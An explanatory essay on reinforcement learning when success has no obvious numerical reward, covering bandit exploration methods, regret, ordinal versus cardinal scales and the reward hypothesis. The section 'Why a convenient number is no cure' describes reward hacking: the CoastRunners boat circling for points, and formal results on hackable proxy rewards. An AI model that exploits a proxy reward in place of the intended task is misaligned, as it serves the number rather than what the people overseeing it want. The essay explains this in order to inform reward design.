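# Reinforcement learning when success cannot easily be given a number

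## What a reward is, and why some tasks have no obvious one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how people and animals learn to choose. Researchers in all these fields take the number for granted, which is harmless in chess, where a win counts +1, a loss −1 and everything else 0. But some tasks, such as teaching a class well or building a house that suits its village, have no obvious score. Experienced people recognise success in such work when they see it, but most of them would not know how to give it a number.

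### A teacher as the agent

Suppose a teacher gives the same lesson on fractions to several classes a year and wants to improve. The teacher is the agent. The environment is whatever the teacher cannot change at will, such as the pupils, the room and the timetable. At each point in the lesson the teacher notices something (blank faces, say) and takes an action, such as working an example on the board or putting the class into pairs. The policy is the rule for choosing those actions, for instance "when half the class is stuck, go back to an example". A trajectory is the record of what the teacher observed and did over one lesson. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, includes rewards in that record, so it runs state, action, reward, state, action, reward. The record can also be kept without rewards, which matters for tasks that have none.

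The agent's aim is the total reward, so a dull ten minutes can be worth it if the rest of the lesson goes better. For a task that ends, the total from time *t* onwards is a plain sum:

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

For a task with no natural end that sum could grow without limit, so the usual total shrinks later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

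With γ at 0.9, a reward eleven steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward one step ahead. Outcomes are uncertain, so the agent maximises the expected total, which weights each possible total by its probability. The definition therefore requires rewards that can be added, scaled down and averaged.

A teacher who always runs a lesson the way that has worked best so far will never learn whether a different opening would work better. Trying actions whose value is still uncertain is called exploration, and an exploration method is a rule for when to do it. One of the simplest is to take the best action found so far most of the time and a random one, say, one time in ten. Murphy (2025) describes this method and its defects in *Reinforcement Learning*. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*,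 find the same dilemma in a student's choice between getting more education and using what they already know. Researchers usually compare exploration methods by average reward, the mean reward per step over many runs, or by regret, the total shortfall against the best choice.

All of this is in order except that nobody in the classroom hands the teacher a number.

### The same gap in models of people and in the training of machines

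A video game awards points, but in natural settings no outside party measures the consequences of each action. What we call rewards, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, are sensations like any others, and the person has to work out their value. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". A scientist who models a teacher's choices as reinforcement learning has to put some reward function (a rule that assigns a reward to what happens) into the model, because the classroom does not supply one.

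People can evidently build their own rules for turning a goal into something that works like a reward. This takes effort, though less when a simple rule will do. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), volunteers learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks a correct answer produced "+1". In others it produced an abstract picture that the screen had just labelled as the goal. Both kinds of feedback carried the same information, yet the 54 participants in the first experiment learned better from points, even when a block used only one goal picture, and they did worse as the number of goal pictures rose from one to four. A second experiment held that number fixed and found that people learned better when a single feature, such as colour, marked out all the goals. Every answer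 in these experiments was plainly right or wrong, so they leave open what people do when the goal is harder to judge, such as giving a good lesson.

When a machine has to learn a task, the engineer has to deal with the gap between the reward and what people want from the work. Murphy notes that reinforcement learning relies on the user to define the reward function. Sutton and Barto describe how this often goes in practice: the designer tries a reward, dislikes what the agent learns, adjusts the reward and tries again. Throughout, the designer is judging the agent by criteria that he or she has not managed to put into the number. If the machine's task is teaching, a poor reward function leads it to give bad lessons, whereas in a model of a human teacher the same flaw gives a wrong description of the teacher.

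### Four situations that look alike

A task can lack a reward for at least four different reasons, even though all such tasks look the same from the outside.

A number for success may exist even when nobody can write the formula for it. Suppose a householder could look round the kitchen each evening and score a robot's tidying out of a hundred, always giving the same kitchen the same score, with every point worth the same. A formula for that score would have to distinguish a clean pan left to dry from a dirty pan left out, and allow for a half-finished jigsaw that must stay where it is. Sutton and Barto mention a household robot as a case where the goal is hard to translate into a reward. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same difficulty as the reason for setting tasks in the video game Minecraft,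 such as building a village house, with no reward function. An engineer could still ask the householder for scores and, with enough of them, might fit a formula that no one could have written directly.

In other tasks the number exists, but nobody can observe it, or nobody can observe it in time. An animal choosing what to eat can't measure the food's nutritional value, still less the effect on its own evolutionary fitness. On Sutton and Barto's account, animals evolved a liking for certain tastes as a substitute, which worked well enough in ancestral environments but can do harm in others. The teacher has the same problem if what matters is how much of the lesson the pupils can still do in ten years. That will be known far too late to help with Thursday's class, so the teacher needs a predictor, which somebody could at least check occasionally against what pupils can do ten years later.

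A third kind of task has an order of outcomes and nothing more. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, lists the grading of leather among his examples of rank order. Imagine an apprentice tanner whose master can take any two hides and point to the better one. Whether the step from third grade to second is as large as the step from second to first may be a question with no answer. (The market will put a price on each grade. That is a fine number for an apprentice who wants money, and a doubtful one for an apprentice who wants to make good leather.)

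In some tasks, even the order of outcomes has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether two more people learning to read can be ranked against two more people living to the age of sixty. An official might face this problem while learning by trial how to divide a district's small budget between evening classes and a clinic. More of either gain is better, but it may be that neither gain is better than the other and that they are not equally good either, which philosophers call incomparability. This is easy to overlook because the official has to spend the money on something. Some economists take "prefers" to mean only "chooses", which makes the order complete by definition, since every forced choice counts as a preference. But if preferring means judging one outcome to be better, some of the official's spending choices will not reflect a preference.

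Confusing these situations does harm, because the remedy for one distorts another. Collecting more marks from the householder brings a fitted formula closer to the truth, but any further marks from the official would also be made up.

### What an order permits and what a scale permits

The tanner has ordinal information, which tells him which outcome is better but not by how much. The householder has cardinal information, which also includes the size of the differences. Stevens distinguished the two by asking how the numbers could be changed without losing any of the information they record.

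Mineral hardness is his classic ordinal scale. Its numbers show only which mineral is harder, so any change that preserves the order is allowed, and 1, 2, 3 could as well be 1, 2, 300. Temperature in Celsius is his example of an interval scale. Converting it to Fahrenheit changes the size of the unit and moves the zero. No other kind of change is allowed, because it would make equal differences unequal. The rise from ten to twenty degrees equals the rise from twenty to thirty, but twenty degrees is not "twice as hot" as ten. Cardinal utility in decision theory is also an interval scale. If *u* is one way of writing it, every other way has the form *a·u + b*, with *a* greater than zero.

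The second kind of change preserves the ranking of options by their average, but the first kind can alter it. A numerical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can be applied to the teacher. Suppose a steady lesson plan is equally likely to end in an outcome numbered 2 or 4, and a daring plan is equally likely to end in one numbered 0 or 5.

| Numbers in use | Steady plan | Daring plan | Higher average |
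|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 2 or 4, average 3 | 0 or 5, average 2.5 | Steady |
| Best outcome renumbered from 5 to 10 | 2 or 4, average 3 | 0 or 10, average 5 | Daring |
| Every number times 4, plus 1 | 9 or 17, average 13 | 1 or 21, average 11 | Steady |

The renumbering in the middle row keeps the four outcomes in the same order. If the teacher knows only that order, the first two rows record the facts equally well, but they lead to different choices of lesson. Total reward has the same problem because it is a sum, and renumbering the outcomes without reordering them can change which of two sums is larger.

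Adding a constant to the total reward for a whole attempt does not change which behavior is best, but adding one to the reward at every step can if attempts vary in length. For example, an agent that loses one point for each step in a maze learns to leave quickly. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains one point per step and does best by never leaving.

The traditional way to get cardinal information from someone's ranking is to ask about gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on that person's scale. The method works for anyone who has settled attitudes to such lotteries, but the tanner may not have any about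 hides.

Stevens thought that means computed on rank-order data were strictly improper, but he conceded that they often led to useful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing them. He pointed out that the error depends on how unequal the steps really are. This tolerance is reasonable for a psychologist summarising test scores. Errors in the numbers matter more for an agent that searches for whatever makes the total as large as possible, because it will pursue high scores even where they are mistaken.

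### Why a convenient number is no cure

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player is meant to finish the course quickly and preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the course, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

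The agent was working correctly, because circling was the best policy for the reward it had. DeepMind (2020) says of the same case that giving points for targets changed which behaviour was optimal. For the same reason, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it may learn to capture them and lose the game. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and so learns to touch it over and over. The designer can add a helpful bonus safely by rating every situation and rewarding only the change in rating (suitably discounted). The gain from reaching the ball and the loss from leaving it then cancel, and the best policy doesn't change. But this method adds to a correct reward, so the designer must already have one.

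*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected total while lowering the expected total of the true reward. It shows that when the agent can adopt any policy, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, a proxy that ranks any policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless. A roughly correct reward therefore can't be assumed safe under unlimited search. This doesn't prove that every proxy will fail in practice, because safe proxies do exist when the agent is confined to a finite set of policies.

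The boat was an easy case, because finishing time is a number anyone could have written down, and one look at the screen showed that the race had gone wrong. A teacher who adopts the end-of-lesson quiz as the reward may drill pupils on it for years before anyone notices what they have forgotten. With the official's budget, there may be no true value to compare the number with, in which case it only reflects somebody's choice of weights, even though it looks like a measurement.

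Researchers and philosophers hold five main views on what to do when a task has no obvious reward. Some think any coherent goal already has a reward function, whether or not anyone has found it. Others think certain goals involve several kinds of good that can't be combined on a single scale. A third view is that a machine can learn the numbers from people's comparisons between outcomes. A fourth is that the numbers are unnecessary because an agent can learn from the order of the outcomes alone. The fifth is that experts can list what good work consists of and score each piece against the list.

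## What average reward does when exploration methods are compared

All five views address what to do when there is no number for success, and they are easier to judge after looking at an experiment that has one. The usual experiment is the *k-armed bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent repeatedly chooses among the same *k* actions. Each action gives a random reward around a fixed mean that the agent doesn't know, and the agent's choices don't change the situation it faces next. Sutton and Barto compare this to a doctor choosing between experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients.

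### The ten-armed testbed

Sutton and Barto generated 2,000 bandit problems with ten actions each. The value of an action is the mean reward it gives, and they drew each problem's ten values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Whenever a method chose an action, it received that action's value plus random noise, also with variance 1. Because of this noise, an agent can easily mistake a mediocre action for a good one after a single try. Each method ran for 1,000 steps on each problem. Its average reward at step 300, for instance, is the mean of 2,000 rewards, one from the 300th step of each problem.

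The methods estimated an action's value by averaging the rewards it had paid so far. Let Q_n be the average of the first n − 1 rewards from an action. Those rewards add up to (n − 1)Q_n, so when the next reward R_n arrives the new average is (R_n + (n − 1)Q_n)/n, which rearranges to

Q_{n+1} = Q_n + (1/n)(R_n − Q_n)

The agent only has to remember the old average and the count. If four lessons with a certain opening averaged 6 and the fifth scored 8, the new estimate is 6 + (8 − 6)/5, or 6.4. The term in brackets is the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward it expected, so even this simple update works only if differences between rewards have a size.

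A greedy method always takes the action with the highest estimate. The teacher could use a simple exploration method called epsilon-greedy, which picks at random (here from all ten actions) with a small probability ε. On the testbed, the greedy method improved slightly faster at first, then levelled off at an average reward of about 1 per step, compared with a best possible of about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were disappointing and it never went back. With ε at 0.1, the agent usually found the best action earlier than with ε at 0.01, but it kept wasting more of its steps on random actions.

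The long-run results follow from a short calculation. Given enough steps, an epsilon-greedy agent tries everything often enough for its estimates to become accurate, so its greedy choice is the best action, worth about 1.55 on average. A random choice is worth 0 on average, because the values were centred on 0. Therefore

long-run average reward = (1 − ε) × 1.55 + ε × 0

This gives about 1.40 for ε = 0.1 and about 1.53 for ε = 0.01. The first agent eventually takes the best action 91 per cent of the time (90 per cent deliberately and 1 per cent by chance), and the second 99.1 per cent. The agent with ε = 0.01 therefore earns a higher average reward eventually, but 1,000 steps are too few for it to catch up, so which agent is better depends on how long they run.

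Epsilon-greedy exploration is also indiscriminate. A random step is as likely to go to an action that has done badly fifty times as to one the agent has barely tried. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total:

Q_t(a) + c·√(ln t / N_t(a))

Here N_t(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action *a* before step *t*, and *c* sets how strongly it explores. The bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the action and grows slowly while the agent tries others. Suppose *c* is 2 at step 100. An action that has averaged 1.0 over fifty tries gets a bonus of 0.61, for a total of 1.61. An action that has averaged 0 over five tries gets a bonus of 1.92, so its total is higher and the agent tries it next. On the testbed, UCB generally earned more reward than epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1, except in the first ten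 steps, when it was trying each action once.

### Regret

Average reward shows how much a method earned, and regret shows how much it missed. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define it after *n* plays as

regret = n·μ* − Σ_j μ_j·E[T_j(n)]

where μ* is the mean reward of the best action, μ_j the mean reward of action *j*, and E[T_j(n)] the expected number of times the method plays action *j*. The same quantity is the sum, over the inferior actions, of each action's gap to the best (written Δ_j) times the expected number of plays the method spends on it. If two methods face the same problem for the same number of steps, n·μ* is the same for both, so the one with the higher expected average reward has the lower regret.

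Regret is useful mainly because of the way it grows. Once its estimates are right, the agent with ε at 0.1 still loses about 0.155 per step on the testbed, or 155 for every further thousand steps, and it will go on doing so forever. Auer and colleagues note that any constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to the number of plays. For a version of UCB called UCB1 they proved that regret never exceeds

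8·Σ_i (ln n)/Δ_i + (1 + π²/3)·Σ_j Δ_j

where the first sum runs over the inferior actions only. The logarithm grows very slowly, and Lai and Robbins had already shown that, under mild assumptions, no method can do better than logarithmic growth. For two machines that pay 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.8, and otherwise nothing, the formula allows a regret of about 1,106 after a million plays. Wolf (2025), in *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, ran UCB on exactly this pair and measured 238, so the guarantee is sound but loose. It also has a condition, which is that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

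Regret can only be computed if the best action and its mean reward are known. Burtini and colleagues point out that this generally confines the measure to simulations. They also complain that researchers define regret inconsistently. Some use the rewards the agent received, some use expected rewards, and some count how often the agent chose an action other than the best one.

### What the number makes possible

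Without a number for each outcome, the first thing we lose is the estimate of an action's value. That estimate is an average, and as the steady and daring lesson plans showed, ranking the outcomes isn't enough to determine which action has the higher average.

UCB adds an uncertainty bonus to an action's average reward, so the two must be in the same units, and the bonus must suit the size of the noise. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how large the bonus must be for two actions with normally distributed rewards. They wrote it as √(2θ·ln t / N) and found that the critical value of θ is the variance of the rewards, σ². At or above that value, regret grows logarithmically. Below it, regret grows roughly as the number of steps raised to the power 1 − θ/σ², so at half the critical value it grows roughly as the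 square root of the number of steps. Exploring too little therefore adds much more regret in the long run than exploring too much. But σ² depends on the units of reward. If someone multiplies all the rewards by 50, the variance rises 2,500 times, and a bonus that was ample becomes far too small. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) includes test problems that differ from others in the set only by this factor of 50. If outcomes can only be ranked, there is no variance to match. An agent could still count how often one action's outcome beats another's and put a margin of error on that frequency, but it would then be estimating something other than the action's expected value.

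Judging whether exploration was worthwhile also requires adding up its losses and gains over time. A teacher who tries an untested way to open a lesson may spoil Thursday's lesson but improve the next nine a little. If each lesson has a numerical reward, the teacher can subtract the loss from the sum of the nine gains. A teacher who knows only that Thursday's lesson was worse than usual and the later ones were better can't tell whether the experiment was worthwhile, and labeling more lessons "worse" or "better" doesn't settle it.

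Average reward also depends on luck. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, stress that the total reward from a single deployment is random, so the same method run twice on the same population will usually earn different amounts. Sutton and Barto averaged over 2,000 runs to remove this luck. Outside a simulation, a researcher may get only one run, and the ordinary confidence interval around its mean reward is unreliable because each choice depended on earlier rewards. Praharaj and colleagues instead fit a simulator to the data from that run, run the method in it many times, and widen the interval to allow for errors in the simulator. This requires a reward that they can simulate and average.

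Averaging over different problems, unlike averaging over repeated runs of one problem, requires a point in one problem to count as much as a point in another. The testbed meets this requirement because all 2,000 problems are generated in the same way. If the teacher's lessons were marked out of ten and the doctor's treatments out of a thousand, a mean over both would mostly reflect the treatments. So a scale that works well within each task can still be useless for comparing across tasks, unless someone decides how to convert points in one task into points in another.

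Most exploration methods have a setting to choose, such as ε or *c*. Sutton and Barto plotted the average reward over all 1,000 steps for each setting of each method. Every method did best at an intermediate setting but performed well over about a tenfold range, and UCB seemed to do best overall. An engineer who could only rank the settings might still find the best one, but wouldn't know whether the second-best was nearly as good or far worse, which matters if the real task will differ a little from the test.

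The learning curve, which plots average reward against the number of steps, has the same problem. On the testbed, the greedy method's curve rises early and then flattens at two thirds of the possible average reward. If outcomes can only be ranked, the vertical axis has no units, so stretching its upper part could make a method that has stalled look as if it were still improving fast. Sutton and Barto also plotted the percentage of runs in which a method took the best action at each step. This percentage still depends on numerical rewards, because the best action is defined as the one with the highest mean reward.

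### Average reward as the agent's goal

The same phrase has a second use that is easy to confuse with the first. For tasks that never end, Sutton and Barto define the quality of a policy π as its long-run rate of reward:

r(π) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h)·Σ_{t=1}^{h} E[R_t | actions chosen by π]

An agent can maximise its long-run average reward instead of a total that gives later rewards less weight. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) recommends the average as the more natural objective for many control tasks that run indefinitely. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the long-run average is not always well defined, and theorists usually add an assumption about the environment to make sure that it is. Sutton and Barto assume that the starting point and any early decision have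 only a temporary effect, which is not true when a treatment can kill the patient.

Researchers use the average reward on the testbed to measure how well an agent performs while it is still learning. They can use this measure even if the agent has some other goal, such as maximizing a discounted total. The long-run average objective, by contrast, doesn't reflect mistakes made during learning. Two agents that both settle on the best policy have the same long-run average, even if one made mistakes for its first million steps, because the effect of any finite run of mistakes vanishes in the limit. An average over the first 1,000 steps includes those early mistakes.

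### The winner can depend on the test

Having a reward doesn't guarantee a general answer to which exploration method is best. Wolf tested eight methods on pairs of machines that pay either 1 or nothing, with a million plays per run and 100 runs per setting. One of the methods, explore-then-commit, tries each machine a fixed number of times and then stays with whichever did better. Some of the resulting regrets, where lower is better, were:

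| Method | Machines paying with probability 0.8 and 0.9 | Machines paying with probability 0.895 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, 10,000 tries of each | 1,000 | 151 |
| UCB | 238 | 1,127 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.005 | 423 | 1,429 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 25,002 | 1,265 |

Explore-then-commit does worse than UCB on the first pair and easily beats it on the second. This is mostly because ten thousand tries of the worse machine reduce the total reward by 1,000 when the gap is 0.1 but by only 50 when the gap is 0.005. The remaining loss of about 100 on the second pair is roughly what one would expect if two runs in a hundred had committed to the wrong machine for good. The two versions of epsilon-greedy also swap ranks, because an agent that explores one step in 200 often fails to tell two nearly equal machines apart.

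Other work supports this. Auer and colleagues tested a version of epsilon-greedy in which ε falls over time, and found no single setting that worked reasonably well on all seven of their test problems. When tuned for each problem, it was almost always the best method. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) introduces a method that matches Thompson sampling (which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far) when there are ten actions, and does much better when there are a thousand. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) tuned one method on 27 problems built from real learning curves. The best setting was 0.1 on eleven of them and between 0.8 and 1.0 on many others, but on most of the problems the differences between settings were small compared with the margin of error, which weakens this evidence.

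A good mean can also include a few terrible runs. Burtini and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries each of two slot machines five times and then always plays the one that did better. One lucky win can leave it playing the worse machine forever. They argue that a method with such variable results may be unacceptable in medicine even if it has the lowest expected regret. This is presumably why *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* reports the median regret and how often the regret was very large over 1,024 runs, as well as the mean.

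These are disagreements about which problems to test on and how to summarise the results. Researchers can investigate them by running more tests, because everybody accepts the rewards. Without agreed rewards, two people can watch the same patients, agree on every outcome and still disagree about which method did better.

### Two scorings of the same patients

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, consider a medical treatment with three possible outcomes: the patient becomes healthy, stays the same or dies. The outcomes have an obvious order, but it isn't obvious how much better each is than the next. Suppose a hospital compares two exploration methods, each of which learns from patient to patient which treatment to give. Method A is cautious and method B is bold. The figures below are invented and given per 100 patients.

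| Method | Dead | Unchanged | Recovered | Average with scores 0, 1, 2 | Average with scores 0, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80 | 20 | 1.20 | 5.2 |
| B | 15 | 40 | 45 | 1.30 | 4.7 |

Both scorings put death below no change and no change below recovery. B wins under the first and A under the second.

Compared with method A, method B leaves 40 fewer patients unchanged, with 25 more recoveries and 15 more deaths. If death, no change and recovery are scored 0, 1 and 2, a death lowers the total as much as a recovery raises it, so the 25 recoveries outweigh the 15 deaths. If they are scored 0, 5 and 6, a death lowers the total five times as much as a recovery raises it, and the deaths outweigh the recoveries. The two methods tie when one death counts for 25/15, or about 1.67, recoveries. Joppen and Fürnkranz point out more generally that any set of numbers fixes how many recoveries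 make up for a death, whether or not the person who chose the numbers had thought about it. A hospital that chose 0, 1 and 2 because they are the first three whole numbers would be treating one recovery as enough to make up for one death.

Another 10,000 patients would make both averages more precise but wouldn't remove the reversal. The median needs only an ordering of outcomes, but it can't distinguish the two methods because the median patient is unchanged under both. Asking people about gambles might determine the middle score.

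Regret inherits the problem, and so does the plain count of inferior choices. Take a drug that cures 60 patients in 100 and kills the other 40, where patients who go without it stay as they are. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 the drug averages 1.2 and going without it averages 1, so an agent that always prescribes the drug never makes an inferior choice. With 0, 5 and 6 the drug averages 3.6 against 5, and the same agent is wrong every time. (Researchers have defined versions of regret that use only comparisons between outcomes, but these change what counts as the best action.)

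Some comparisons don't depend on which scores are chosen. If B had caused more recoveries than A and no more deaths, it would have won under every scoring that keeps the outcomes in the same order. The choice of scores can change the winner only when each method does better at a different end of the scale. This is likely when one method takes more risks than the other, as is often the case with exploration methods.

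## The view that every coherent goal has a reward function

The hospital could choose between methods A and B if it had a score for how bad it is to leave a patient unchanged. On one view, that score already exists for anyone whose preferences are consistent, and the hospital only has to find it.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the general idea in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. He still holds this view. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, it is one of three core principles of Oak, his proposed design for an agent that learns only from experience. In a summary of Sutton's 2025 talk on Oak, the blogger galtay reports that Sutton wants a single number for simplicity.

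The hypothesis doesn't require anyone to know the number, or the number to represent pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports a discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas distinguished reward from pleasure, and gives the example of an athlete who trains through pain. The reward could also be the welfare of other people.

The best argument for the hypothesis starts from the fact that an agent with several aims can still do only one thing at a time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) consider a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Every time it brakes or overtakes, it trades a little of one aim for another. If it always trades at the same rates, those rates can be used to combine all three aims into one total. If it doesn't, it will sometimes give up safety for punctuality, then later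 give up more punctuality than it gained to get the same safety back.

Bowling and colleagues point out that if intelligence is the ability to compute how to achieve goals, and every goal can be expressed as a reward function, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

### Four conditions on preferences

To make "consistent" precise, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between trajectories. Outcomes are uncertain, so the preferences must also cover lotteries, in which each trajectory has some probability. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that ranking outcomes alone doesn't settle some choices, such as the choice between no change and an even chance of recovery or death.

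In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, for preferences between lotteries. Modern accounts usually list four axioms.

*Completeness* means that, of any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or judges them equally good. Judging them equally good is different from having no view, so anyone who believes that some lotteries can't be compared will reject this axiom.

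*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A teacher who preferred plan 1 to plan 2, plan 2 to plan 3 and plan 3 to plan 1 would regret any plan she picked.

*Independence* is less obvious. Suppose a doctor prefers treatment X to treatment Y for a patient, but the patient might move to another hospital before either can begin. Independence means that the doctor should still plan on X. If the patient moves, the plan makes no difference, and if the patient stays, the doctor faces the original choice. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest imagining that chance has already decided the outcome but nobody has seen it yet.

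*Continuity* means that if a patient prefers recovery to no change, and no change to death, then some gamble between recovery and death is exactly as good to them as no change. A patient who would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of death to recover violates this axiom. Most people who agree to a general anaesthetic evidently accept such a risk.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

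u(lottery) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The function is an interval scale, so its unit and zero can be chosen freely. The person supplied only preferences, but the risks they will accept show how large the steps between outcomes are for them, so the result is cardinal information. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of the theorem, so any dispute has to be about the axioms.

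### Putting a number on an unchanged patient

The usual proof of the theorem uses gambles to find the numbers, like the one between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the same method works for the hospital. We give recovery the value 1 and death the value 0, and find the probability *p* at which "unchanged" is exactly as good as a gamble that ends in recovery with probability *p* and in death otherwise. That gamble has an expected utility of *p*, so "unchanged" has the value *p* too.

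Method A left 80 patients in 100 unchanged and 20 recovered. Under method B, 15 died, 40 were unchanged and 45 recovered. The averages are therefore

method A: 0.80p + 0.20

method B: 0.40p + 0.45

and A is better exactly when 0.40p is more than 0.25, that is, when *p* exceeds 0.625.

The threshold is itself one of these gambles. By independence, the hospital can ignore the outcomes that the two methods have in common. This leaves 40 patients who stay unchanged under A, while under B 25 recover and 15 die, so each of the 40 has a 0.625 chance of recovery and a 0.375 chance of death under B. The hospital can therefore choose between the methods by deciding whether it would accept that gamble for a patient who could otherwise stay as he is.

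The two scorings that ranked these methods differently now have a meaning. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 put *p* at 0.5, which makes staying ill only as good as a coin toss between cure and death. That would be absurd for a sprained wrist but might not be for an agonising disease. Scores of 0, 5 and 6 put *p* at about 0.83.

If the hospital wants the value of *p*, it can repeatedly halve the range of possible values, as Bowling and colleagues do in an algorithm for constructing rewards. It first offers the gamble at 0.5. If the person would rather stay unchanged, *p* must be higher, so the next offer is 0.75. After seven answers, the range is less than 0.01 wide.

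This works for a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but psychologists, especially Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have shown that people's choices often don't. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, so someone who chooses inconsistently may still have a coherent goal. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it is less help to the hospital, which has to get *p* from somebody's answers. If those answers violate independence, different sets of gambles will give different values of *p*. The theorem also doesn't determine whose *p* to use when patients and doctors disagree.

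The averages above also depend on the assumption that what happens to one patient counts the same whatever happens to the others. A hospital might consider fifteen deaths in a month more than fifteen times as bad as one, because they would destroy public trust. Its preferences could still satisfy all four axioms, but it would be assigning utilities to whole months, and those utilities would not be sums of scores for single patients.

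### From whole trajectories to single steps

Reinforcement learning needs a number after every action, whereas the theorem supplies one for a whole trajectory. There is an easy way to get from one to the other. Let *h* be the trajectory so far and *t* the latest step, meaning what the agent has just observed and done. Pay the agent the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, minus the utility of the empty trajectory, which we can set to 0. On a generous reading, then, the four axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true. However, the reward at each step can depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past. Some researchers instead score entire trajectories without assuming that the score splits into rewards for steps, as in the formal model in *Modeling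 Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025).

Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. If a teacher's reward is Markov, working an example in front of blank faces must earn the same reward the fifth time as the first, unless the teacher's observation includes how many examples the class has already seen.

Bowling and colleagues found the extra condition under which a Markov reward exists. They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two ways in which things might continue after a step *t*. The axiom means that putting *t* first multiplies the difference between A and B by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every A and B:

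u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

The axiom is stated in terms of gambles, without mentioning utilities. Suppose γ(t) is 1 and *t* is a five-minute recap at the start of a lesson. A teacher tosses a coin to decide what to teach. Under one arrangement, heads means the recap followed by lesson A, and tails means lesson B alone. Under the other, heads means the recap followed by lesson B, and tails means lesson A alone. Both arrangements give even chances of A and B and an even chance of a recap. They differ only in which lesson the recap goes with, and the axiom requires the teacher to be indifferent between them. For smaller values of γ(t), the coin is biased and lands heads with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)).

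The rest is short. Let B be the empty trajectory, in which nothing further happens, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step *t* on its own. The equation becomes

u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A)

Applying it to A's first step, then the next, and so on, turns the utility of any trajectory into a discounted sum of single-step rewards. In their *Markov Reward Theorem*, Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. They have also published a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, but not up to adding a constant, which is why two extra points per step gave the agent in the maze a different goal.

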